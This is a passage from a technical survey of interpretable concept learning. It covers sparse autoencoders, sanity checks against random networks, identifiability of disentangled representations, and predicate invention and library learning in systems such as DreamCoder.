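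Parchami-Araghi and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier. The later layers receive only its reconstruction, so the classification depends entirely on the autoencoder's features. They also use layers that have no added constants and act as a weighted sum for any given image, so the features' contributions add up exactly to the score for each class. For example, a feature for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of one image's "school bus" score. All classes share the same features, and the model remained competitive with ordinary networks on ImageNet.

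Concepts are usually graded by comparing them with object parts that people have outlined. Counting only overlap with those outlines would wrongly mark two of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' features as failures. One responded to ships' masts, which nobody had outlined, and the other picked out a blaze on a dog more finely than the annotations did. The researchers instead used a separate vision network to test whether the regions that activate a feature resemble one another.

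A related model from the same institute splits an image into patches and translates each patch's representation into concepts with short labels, according to *When AI reveals what it sees* (idw, 2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics.

### Splitting a labelled concept

In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) treat the leakage in a concept embedding model's vectors as a source of new concepts. If a model learns "contains vegetables" from pictures of kitchens, its vector for that concept may differ between kitchens with onions and kitchens with carrots, although nobody labelled the onions or carrots.

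Their method, Concept Splitting, works as follows:

1. Train a concept embedding model with the coarse labels, and save its vector for "contains vegetables" for every training image.
2. Separate the images in which the model predicts vegetables from those in which it does not, and train a sparse autoencoder on each group of vectors.
3. Treat each feature as a new yes-or-no label. Images that activate it have the sub-concept, and the others do not.
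4. Look at the images that activate a feature most strongly to work out what it means.
5. Train a new model on the original labels and the new ones, with each sub-concept tied to its parent.

The new model bases the probability of vegetables partly on the most likely vegetable. If onions score 0.8, carrots score 0.3, and the strongest sub-concept found among the kitchens without vegetables scores 0.1, the model averages 0.8 and 0.9 (1 − 0.1) and gives vegetables a probability of 0.85.

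Hill and colleagues tested whether the discovered sub-concepts matched concepts they had withheld from training, such as "the top digit is 6" in a task of adding two handwritten digits. The average AUC was 0.93 for the digits and for a set of simple shapes, 0.88 for kitchens and for animals, and 0.85 for birds. A model with the same structure but no labels for the sub-concepts scored between 0.73 and 0.88. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted only sub-concepts that matched a withheld concept with an AUC above 0.7. The test also gives no credit for sub-concepts that nobody had anticipated.

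ImageNet has no such hidden labels, so Hill and colleagues had a vision-language model name the sub-concepts and asked 20 people to judge them. Participants accepted the name as an example of the parent concept in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for random words. This includes the 7.3% of cases in which they judged the two names to mean the same thing, so not every sub-concept was narrower than its parent. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept 54.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random images. Wrong names and badly sorted images would both lower that figure, and the study does not separate the two effects.

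The new models, with finer concepts, were at most two percentage points less accurate than the concept embedding models they came from. On the bird data, for instance, accuracy fell from 76% to 74%.

Correcting the discovered sub-concepts generally improved the models' answers, though some corrections had no effect and a few made the answers slightly worse. On the bird and kitchen data, corrections helped more than they did in a model that listed concepts and sub-concepts side by side. However, the design limits corrections because when a person confirms that onions are present, the model sets every other vegetable under the same parent to zero. This suits sub-concepts that exclude one another, such as the possible values of a digit, better than ingredients that often appear together.

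*Digging Deeper* (2026), by the same three researchers, adds another level with an autoencoder whose features have small dictionaries of their own. In pictures of kitchens, the autoencoder found sub-concepts such as "apple", with an average AUC of 0.80, and narrower ones such as "red apple", with 0.79. The starting labels covered neither level. Corrections again usually helped, but some lowered accuracy.

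### Turning features into hypotheses about data

Sparse autoencoders can also help researchers who have no interest in the network itself. Suppose someone has thousands of headlines and knows how many clicks each received, but not what makes people click. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for proposing answers. A language model first turns each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks the embeddings down into about a thousand features. A regression with a penalty on its weights then picks a fixed number of features, such as 20, that best predict the clicks. Finally, a language model compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. Each description gives a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more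 clicks".

The regression selects the feature, but the researcher will use the description, and the two may not pick out the same texts. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on what the translation can lose. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active and Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the description. If the outcome Y lies between 0 and 1, the predictive strength of the description is

S(Ẑ) = | E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Ẑ = 0] |

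and S(Z) is the same quantity for the feature. Then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]}

Recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits. Suppose the feature separates the outcomes by 0.30, the lower of recall and precision is 0.90, and neither the feature nor the concept appears in more than 5% of texts. Then δ is at most 0.105, so the description must separate the outcomes by at least 0.195. If the lower value is 0.70 instead, δ can reach 0.316, which is more than 0.30, so the description is no longer guaranteed to separate the outcomes at all. The descriptions therefore still need testing on fresh data.

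Movva and colleagues ran that test on headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. They generated 20 hypotheses for each dataset, had a language model mark which held-out texts fitted each one, and counted the hypotheses that still predicted the outcome with all 20 in the same regression. The significance threshold was 0.0025, to allow for testing 20 at once. Of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three competing methods. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while one competitor took 15 hours and cost $70.

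On the restaurant reviews, a method that prompts a language model directly for hypotheses predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did. But that method's strongest hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, nearly restate the rating. HypotheSAEs produced more specific ones, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

The published version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* also tests whether the findings add to what experts already knew. An earlier study of the congressional speeches had listed 300 phrases typical of one party. Those phrases alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised the AUC to 0.74. Of the 33 hypotheses, 28 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. For the headlines, adding the 15 significant hypotheses to five from an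 earlier study that used language models raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

The new finding is usually a connection, such as the one between surprise and clicks, and it needs interpreting. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", probably because Republicans held the majority in both chambers at the time and handled much of the routine procedure. Upworthy showed readers different headlines at random, so differences in clicks between two headlines are effects of the wording. But headlines that mention surprise may also differ from others in other ways, so testing the effect of surprise itself would require changing only that.

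Other researchers have extended the approach. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for other variables the researcher names. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applies the approach to economics, with formal tests for many hypotheses at once. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to find readable signs of AI-written text, which then serve as a strong classifier. The essay *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares the outputs of different language models and reports that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models.

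### Plausible features from random networks

A feature can have a clear description even if the network never learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words really activated that feature.

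For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores. Chance alone does not explain the overlap, because scores were close to chance in a control that replaced each word with fresh noise every time it appeared. The gap was wider for the smaller models, and earlier work on a one-layer language model and on chess had found clear differences between trained and random networks.

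Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes partly from the text. Any one word is rare, and a random network passes on enough of its input for an autoencoder to find an easily described feature for that word. They also measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of words, as abstract concepts should, while in random networks they stayed tied to one word or a few. So the trained networks did contain more than the random ones, but the usual score did not show this.

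Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the right features when the answer is known. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, with some directions much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71% of its variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. Autoencoders that reconstruct data similarly well can therefore differ greatly in how many of the true directions they recover.

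Korznikov and colleagues used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed part of the network at or near random values. In one version the dictionary directions could not move, and in another they had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
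| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines were not entirely random, since training could still adjust the parts that were not fixed, and a turn of 37 degrees leaves some room for learning. But the scores were so close that a high score does not show that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. The bird classifiers built on random phrases had the same problem.

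### Simple baselines and reconstruction error

Peng and colleagues summarise two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not outperform simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than one trained directly on the language model's activations, even when data were scarce or labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in text and for making a model include them in its answers. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and asking for a concept in the prompt steered the model better. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

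The detection results are weak partly because a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it replaces. In the numerical example above, the single feature turned (1.3, 1.6) into (1.2, 1.6), and any later computation that depended on the missing 0.1 would change. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a method that breaks down the input instead of an activation. Passing an imperfect reconstruction to a classifier can change both its answer and how it reaches it, so the method adds the leftover error back as an extra term, which restores the original prediction exactly.

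The extra term has no readable meaning, so it works like a side channel. The more important the term is, the less complete the explanation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid the term by running the network on the reconstruction alone. This makes their explanation exact, but only for the new network, not the original.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that these results concern tasks in which a person names the concept in advance. Asking a language model is a good way to find out whether a text mentions dogs, but it is much less useful for listing every concept that might predict clicks. They think autoencoders have an advantage in finding such concepts. An unreliable feature also does less damage there, because once the feature has suggested a hypothesis, researchers can discard the feature, label the texts for the concept directly,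 and use those labels to reject the hypothesis if it is wrong.

This answers the objections well for HypotheSAEs, whose claims are about headlines and speeches. If a feature from a random network led to a hypothesis that held up on new headlines, the hypothesis would be just as good. Peng and colleagues also mention two views that differ from theirs. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering language models, involve known concepts. Others expect autoencoders to become competitive on those problems too, and recent work has reported better steering with more carefully chosen features.

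Claims about a network's own reasoning are harder to defend. Peng and colleagues' main example is a study by Lindsey and colleagues of a language model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended in that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers then edited the model's internal activity to confirm this. But in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, partly random dictionaries did as well as trained ones. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction influences the output, but not that the network itself uses that direction as a single concept.

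By 2026 the critics were asking for better controls but had not called for abandoning the method. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomised networks and directly measuring how abstract the features are. Korznikov and colleagues propose their partly random autoencoders as a minimum test for new designs.

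## Whether data alone determine which concepts are learned

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features from different random starting points. This raises doubt about whether data alone determine the concepts found by any method that works without labels. Concepts are identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one set of them, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. Much of the theory of identifiability comes from earlier work on images, where researchers hoped models would discover the factors behind a picture on their own.

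### One coordinate for each factor

A picture of a shape on a plain background depends on a few factors, such as the shape's size, position and brightness. A representation of the picture is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of the representation's coordinates. Each coordinate then stands for one concept.

Most methods for learning such representations without labels build on the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns a picture x into a mean and a variance for each coordinate. The program draws a random list of values z from those distributions, and the decoder tries to rebuild the picture from z. One method, the β-VAE of 2017, trains both networks to maximise

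E[ log p(x | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original picture a high probability. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from a fixed distribution p(z), whose coordinates are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a single coordinate with mean μ and variance σ², this distance is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A coordinate that doesn't depend on the picture has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it adds no penalty. One with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.70, or 10.8 if β is 4, and improves the objective only if it raises the first term by more than that. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary variational autoencoder. Larger values penalise information about the picture more heavily and push the coordinates towards independence, in the hope that independent coordinates will match the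 real factors.

### Two explanations of the same pictures

Independence is not enough to find the real factors. Suppose pictures depend on two independent factors, size z₁ and brightness z₂, each following the standard normal distribution. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both new variables have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Normal variables built this way are independent if their covariance is zero, so (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). But each new variable mixes size with brightness. If size rises from 1 to 2 while brightness stays at 1, u₁ goes from 1.41 to 2.12 and u₂ from 0 to 0.71.

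A decoder can recover the original factors from the new ones, since z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2. It can therefore produce the same pictures with the same probabilities from either pair, so no number of unlabelled pictures will show which pair is the real one.

If size and brightness are normally distributed and their points form a round cloud, the cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the data cannot show whether the two factors have been mixed. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the points would fill a square, and a rotation would show. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem remains for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, if the model may be nonlinear. Infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution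 of the factors unchanged while making every output depend on every factor almost everywhere.

Their proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value by the probability of a value that low or lower. This spreads every factor evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each result into the matching value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate the normal variables so that each new one mixes all the old ones.
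4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, step 2 turns the values 0.84 and 0.50 into 1 and 0. The rotation above changes both numbers to 0.71, and step 4 then changes both to 0.76. If the first factor drops to 0.50, both outputs become 0.50. The outputs still fill the square evenly, but they no longer match the factors.

A method given only pictures may still find the real factors, since real pictures have structure that a well-chosen model could use. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success depends on assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state these assumptions.

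### More than 12,000 models

To test existing methods in practice, the same researchers trained six of them on seven collections of simple images with known true factors. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, such as different values of β, and from 50 random starting points. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. Because of the starting point, a run with a poor setting could score higher than a run with a good one.

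Someone without labels would also struggle to identify the runs that happened to disentangle well, because reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels did not reliably predict disentanglement. When the researchers chose the best settings on one dataset and applied them to another, the result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model in only 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version, points out that the measures also do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

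### Assumptions that rule out the mixtures

Extra information can distinguish size and brightness from their mixtures. The simplest kind is a label. If people label a few pictures with the size of the shape, a coordinate that follows u₁ will fit those labels badly. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes how a few fully labelled examples can guide training directly.

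Pairs of pictures can replace labels. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of two video frames of a robot arm taken close together, in which some joint angles will have changed and others will not. If only size differs between two pictures, only one coordinate changes in the true representation, but both change in a representation whose two coordinates each mix size with another factor. A method can therefore prefer the representation in which fewer coordinates change. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) does this without being told which factors changed. Its basic version assumes that the same number of factors changes in every pair, and an extension relaxes that assumption. Factors that always change together still cannot be separated. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019)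 works out what different kinds of supervision can and cannot guarantee, including labels for some factors, pairs known to share a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

Data from several environments can also rule out mixtures. Suppose a second set of pictures comes from a place where sizes vary more, so that z₁ has a variance of 4. Size and brightness are still independent there, but u₁ and u₂ now have a correlation of 0.6. Requiring independence in both environments therefore rules out this mixture. Excluding every nonlinear mixture takes more environments, and a standard result requires 2n + 1 for n factors.

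### Learning by comparing classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, avoid that requirement by using the pattern of which classes have which concepts. Their theorem does not assume any particular formula for how concepts produce the data. It assumes the following:

- Each observation is x = f(z), where f is unknown but smooth and invertible. Some concepts, z_A, depend on the class, and the others, z_B, do not. Given the class, the concepts in z_A are independent of one another and of z_B.
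- For every concept in z_A, there is a group of classes in which exactly one class has that concept, while the remaining classes in the group together have all the other concepts in z_A. The paper's name for this condition is structural diversity.
- For each class, its effects on its concepts vary enough across the data to be linearly independent, and no accidental cancellations hide them. Any region of concept values with nonzero probability, unless z_B alone defines it, has different probabilities under at least two classes.
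- The learned model reproduces the distribution of observations for every class exactly, using no more links between classes and concepts than the true process has.

Under these conditions, each learned class-dependent concept is an invertible function of exactly one true concept, ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)), where π is a reordering. The model also separates the concepts in z_B from those in z_A, but only as a block, without separating the concepts in z_B from one another.

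The pattern in this table, with invented animals, satisfies structural diversity:

| | Animal A | Animal B | Animal C | Animal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fur | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Long tail | yes | no | yes | no |

Comparing A with C isolates stripes, because C lacks stripes but has fur and a long tail. Comparing A with B isolates fur, and comparing A with D isolates the long tail.

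Many real classes have no such pattern. If several dog breeds all bark and have fur, and no breed has a trait of its own, the learner has nothing to compare. For those cases, Zheng and colleagues prove a weaker result about pairs of classes. If sharks are ocean predators with sleek bodies and turtles are ocean animals with shells, comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but it does not separate "predator" from "sleek body".

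In experiments on artificial data, the method recovered the true concepts much better when the conditions held than when they did not. On pictures of clothing, it found coordinates that changed a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width, though the only evidence for this is that the altered pictures look right. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. It also requires class labels, so it does not show that concepts can be learned from unlabelled data.

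### Sparsity as an assumption

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but their assumption that only a few concepts are active at once also discourages features that mix concepts. If each activation contains only size or only brightness, all the points lie on two lines. A dictionary with those two directions can represent each point with one feature, whereas a rotated dictionary needs two.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder's best solution is unique in the extreme case where almost every input has just one active concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a more general theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, that small groups of directions never nearly cancel out, and that the data vary richly within every group of K. Any other dictionary that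 fits exactly and avoids cancellation must use at least K directions for some inputs, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M directions. If it has the same M and K, it is the same dictionary apart from the order of its directions.

Without such conditions, two encoders can activate different features even when they share a fixed dictionary and reconstruct the data equally well. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves this for some dictionaries and shows that the ambiguity nearly disappears if the error is small, concepts combine in varied enough ways, and directions that occur together are close to perpendicular. On artificial data, two runs of one of the paper's designs activated almost exactly the same features. On a real language model, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of the four compared but also the least agreement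 between runs.

### How far separate runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a much larger dictionary. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

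Other studies report higher agreement, partly because they measure it differently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features on language model activations, which is different from the share of features that match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%.

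The unstable features were rarer and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Together, though, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Training recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but recovered these 20 only about a quarter of the time. Each run divided up the plane differently, which is the rotation problem confined to one part of the space.

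More data make features more stable only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after training on 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the strict two-way test to compare autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, the share of matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at those smaller sizes, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features have stopped changing.

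Peng, Kleinberg and Garg varied the size of the dictionary, using two models that turn texts into embeddings. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072. Dictionaries of equal size trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Peng and colleagues take these results as evidence that autoencoders find real units, starting with the most common. Paulo and Belrose had concluded that features diverge as dictionaries grow. The findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions, because the matched 70% is roughly 2,900 directions, about 2% of the largest dictionary. A stable core of common features can therefore coexist with many rare ones that vary from run to run.

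Disagreement between runs shows that one autoencoder's features are not a complete list of the network's concepts. Both runs can still be correct if each has found a different part of a longer list, so Nelson and colleagues go too far when they argue that two runs proposing different mechanisms cannot both be correct. A feature that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was accurate even though it had no counterpart in the other run.

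Agreement between runs is useful evidence because checking for it can expose failures that descriptions miss. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a GPT-2 with random weights received good descriptions, as those from Heap and colleagues' random networks had, but few of the features were stable. Agreement cannot prove that features are the network's own units, because every run uses the same method and may repeat its mistakes.

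### Identified but not understood

An identified factor can still mean nothing to a person. Zheng and colleagues' theorem identifies each concept only up to an invertible function, so a coordinate for size might decrease as size increases or have a distorted scale, and it has no name. In scientific data, the true factor might be a property that nobody has a word for. Identifiability doesn't involve the user or the translation that Barbiero and colleagues' interpretability test depends on.

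People can also understand factors that the data do not identify. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are the height and width of a rectangle, measured from their averages, instead of size and brightness. Then u₁ is the rectangle's overall size and u₂ is how tall it is compared with its width. People can understand both pairs, and might want either one depending on the task.

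## Inventing symbolic concepts in logic and program learning

Some learning systems define each new concept as a logical rule or a short piece of code, built from terms the system already has, so nobody has to look for the concept in a network's activations afterwards. Inductive logic programming, a field that dates from around 1990, uses rules. A learner receives background facts, examples of a relation and counterexamples, and searches for rules that fit them all.

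### Eight rules or three

Suppose a learner knows only who is whose mother and father, and has to define "great-grandparent". In the notation of the field, mother(A,B) means that A is the mother of B, the sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The learner can write one rule for each route through the family tree:

```
great_grandparent(A,D) :- mother(A,B), mother(B,C), mother(C,D).
great_grandparent(A,D) :- mother(A,B), mother(B,C), father(C,D).
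great_grandparent(A,D) :- mother(A,B), father(B,C), mother(C,D).
great_grandparent(A,D) :- mother(A,B), father(B,C), father(C,D).
great_grandparent(A,D) :- father(A,B), mother(B,C), mother(C,D).
great_grandparent(A,D) :- father(A,B), mother(B,C), father(C,D).
great_grandparent(A,D) :- father(A,B), father(B,C), mother(C,D).
great_grandparent(A,D) :- father(A,B), father(B,C), father(C,D).
```

There are eight rules because each of the three steps can go through a mother or a father. A learner that can add a relation of its own needs only three:

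```
great_grandparent(A,D) :- inv(A,B), inv(B,C), inv(C,D).
inv(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

The new relation holds when A is B's mother or father. People would call it "parent", but the learner has no such word and prints a placeholder. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) uses the grandparent version of this example, which takes four rules without the new relation and three with it. Defining an ancestor n generations back takes 2ⁿ rules without "parent" and still three with it.

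Logicians call a property or relation a predicate, so this step is known as predicate invention. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021) defines an invented predicate as one that appears in the learned rules but in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. Invention is useful if it allows a solution with fewer occurrences of relations than any solution without it. Here the number falls from 32 to 8. Invention is necessary if the learner's permitted set of programs contains no solution without it. The paper's experiments allowed at most three rules, a limit that excludes the eight-rule program and makes "parent" necessary.

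### Searching for a relation nobody supplied

A learner has to decide when to invent a relation, how many arguments to give it and whether to keep it. CIGOL, an early system described in *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988), involved a person in these decisions. It generated sub-concepts from examples and then asked its human teacher to name them.

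A later system, Metagol, relies on templates that the user writes. One template lets it define a relation by chaining two others. For example, if Metagol is given an operation that removes the first item of a list and has to learn to remove the first four, it can chain the operation with itself to invent a relation that removes two items, then chain that relation with itself. If the user's templates are insufficient, Metagol finds no solution.

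Cropper and Morel's system, POPPI, doesn't use templates. It generates a program, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to rule out other programs. For instance, a rule that every mother is a great-grandparent wrongly covers some counterexamples. Adding more rules can't remove those errors, so POPPI discards every program that contains that rule. If a program misses a true example, adding conditions to its rules can't fix that, so POPPI discards all the stricter versions. It tries small programs before large ones, so it invents a relation like "parent" when doing so makes the program shorter.

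Such systems were exceptions. In *Inductive logic programming at 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) reported that many logic learners struggled to invent predicates, and that most of the others needed a lot of guidance from the user. Some recent results still contain no invented relation. *ANDRE* (2026) describes a learner based on neural networks. In one test, the system received facts about mothers and fathers and returned the four long rules for "grandparent" without inventing "parent".

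An invented relation is more useful if the learner keeps it for later tasks. But irrelevant relations make the search harder, so learners also need ways to forget relations or reorganize what they have stored. Cropper and colleagues describe a program, Knorf, that rewrites a learner's stored knowledge using newly invented relations and can shrink it by half or more.

### DreamCoder's growing library

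DreamCoder applies the same idea to computer programs. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, gave it collections of tasks, each specified by a few examples, and a small set of basic operations. It repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. Waking: it searches for programs that solve the tasks, while a neural network suggests which operations to try.
2. Abstraction: it looks for fragments that its solutions share, and stores the most valuable ones in a library as new functions.
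3. Dreaming: it trains the neural network on tasks it has solved and on problems made from random combinations of library functions.

In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for the library L that maximises

P(L) · Πₓ max_ρ P(x | ρ) P(ρ | L)

where x runs over the tasks and ρ over equivalent ways of writing the program that solved each task. For tasks with fixed inputs and outputs, P(x|ρ) is 1 if the program works and 0 if it does not. The other two probabilities are higher for shorter libraries and for programs that are short when written with the library's functions. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of lengths, so DreamCoder is in effect minimising

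length of L + Σₓ length of the shortest working program for x, written with L

A new function makes the library longer, and DreamCoder keeps it only if it shortens the programs by more than that.

Programs sometimes share a fragment that becomes visible only after they are rewritten. In one example, DreamCoder had one program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number, each with its own loop. After rewriting, both contained the same fragment, a function that applies a given operation to every item, which programmers call "map". There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the two programs, and DreamCoder used a compact data structure to represent them all within minutes.

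Functions in the library can build on earlier ones. On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, and then the nth largest. Finally, it sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls. The same program written with only the starting operations needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find that version.

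DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems, such as turning a name into initials, before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Some of that gain comes from the trained neural network. Removing either the library or the network lowered performance across the tested domains.

Ellis and colleagues also gave DreamCoder numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, along with arithmetic and basic list operations. After eight cycles, it had found 93% of the laws and identities. It first built tools for vectors, such as the inner product, and then a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. The researchers had generated the data from the laws, so DreamCoder didn't have to work out which quantities to measure.

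In another experiment, the system started with little more than the operations of the 1959 programming language Lisp and a way to write recursive functions. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved 20 introductory programming exercises and rebuilt the standard functions for working with lists. These concepts were new to the system, but Ellis and colleagues could recognise them in its library because programmers and physicists already had names for them. A useful function with no human counterpart would have been harder to interpret.

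### Names and phrases from language models

*LILO* (2023) added language models to library learning. A language model proposes programs, and a compression program called Stitch extracts the fragments they share as reusable functions. The language model then writes a name and a short description for each function, based on its code and examples of its use. The descriptions help people understand the functions and help the language model use them in later programs. In tests on text editing, questions about simple scenes, and drawing, LILO solved more complex tasks than DreamCoder.

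LaSR, a 2024 method for finding equations that fit data, keeps a library of phrases instead of functions. It builds on an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes and combines formulas and keeps the best. From time to time, a language model describes what the successful formulas have in common, and LaSR stores the description. The model then uses the stored descriptions to suggest new formulas, and the best of these lead to revised descriptions. LaSR recovered more equations from a standard physics set than earlier methods did. A phrase can convey a loose idea that no single function captures, but it has no exact definition to check a formula against.

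Later work used language models in predicate invention. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used language models only to name predicates and left the invention to other programs. They replaced the names in sets of rules with placeholders and asked seven models, most of them from 2024, to supply new names. On a set of family relations, three models named every predicate correctly and two small models named none correctly.

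The researchers had written most of these rules themselves, about familiar relations such as siblings and cousins. The models did worse when they had to name a relation from its use alone. Only the two OpenAI models identified an unnamed relation in a rule for the least common multiple as multiplication. Gentili and colleagues also tested rules about the ring structures of chemical compounds. They could not tell whether most of the suggested names were meaningful, and concluded that a chemist would have to decide.

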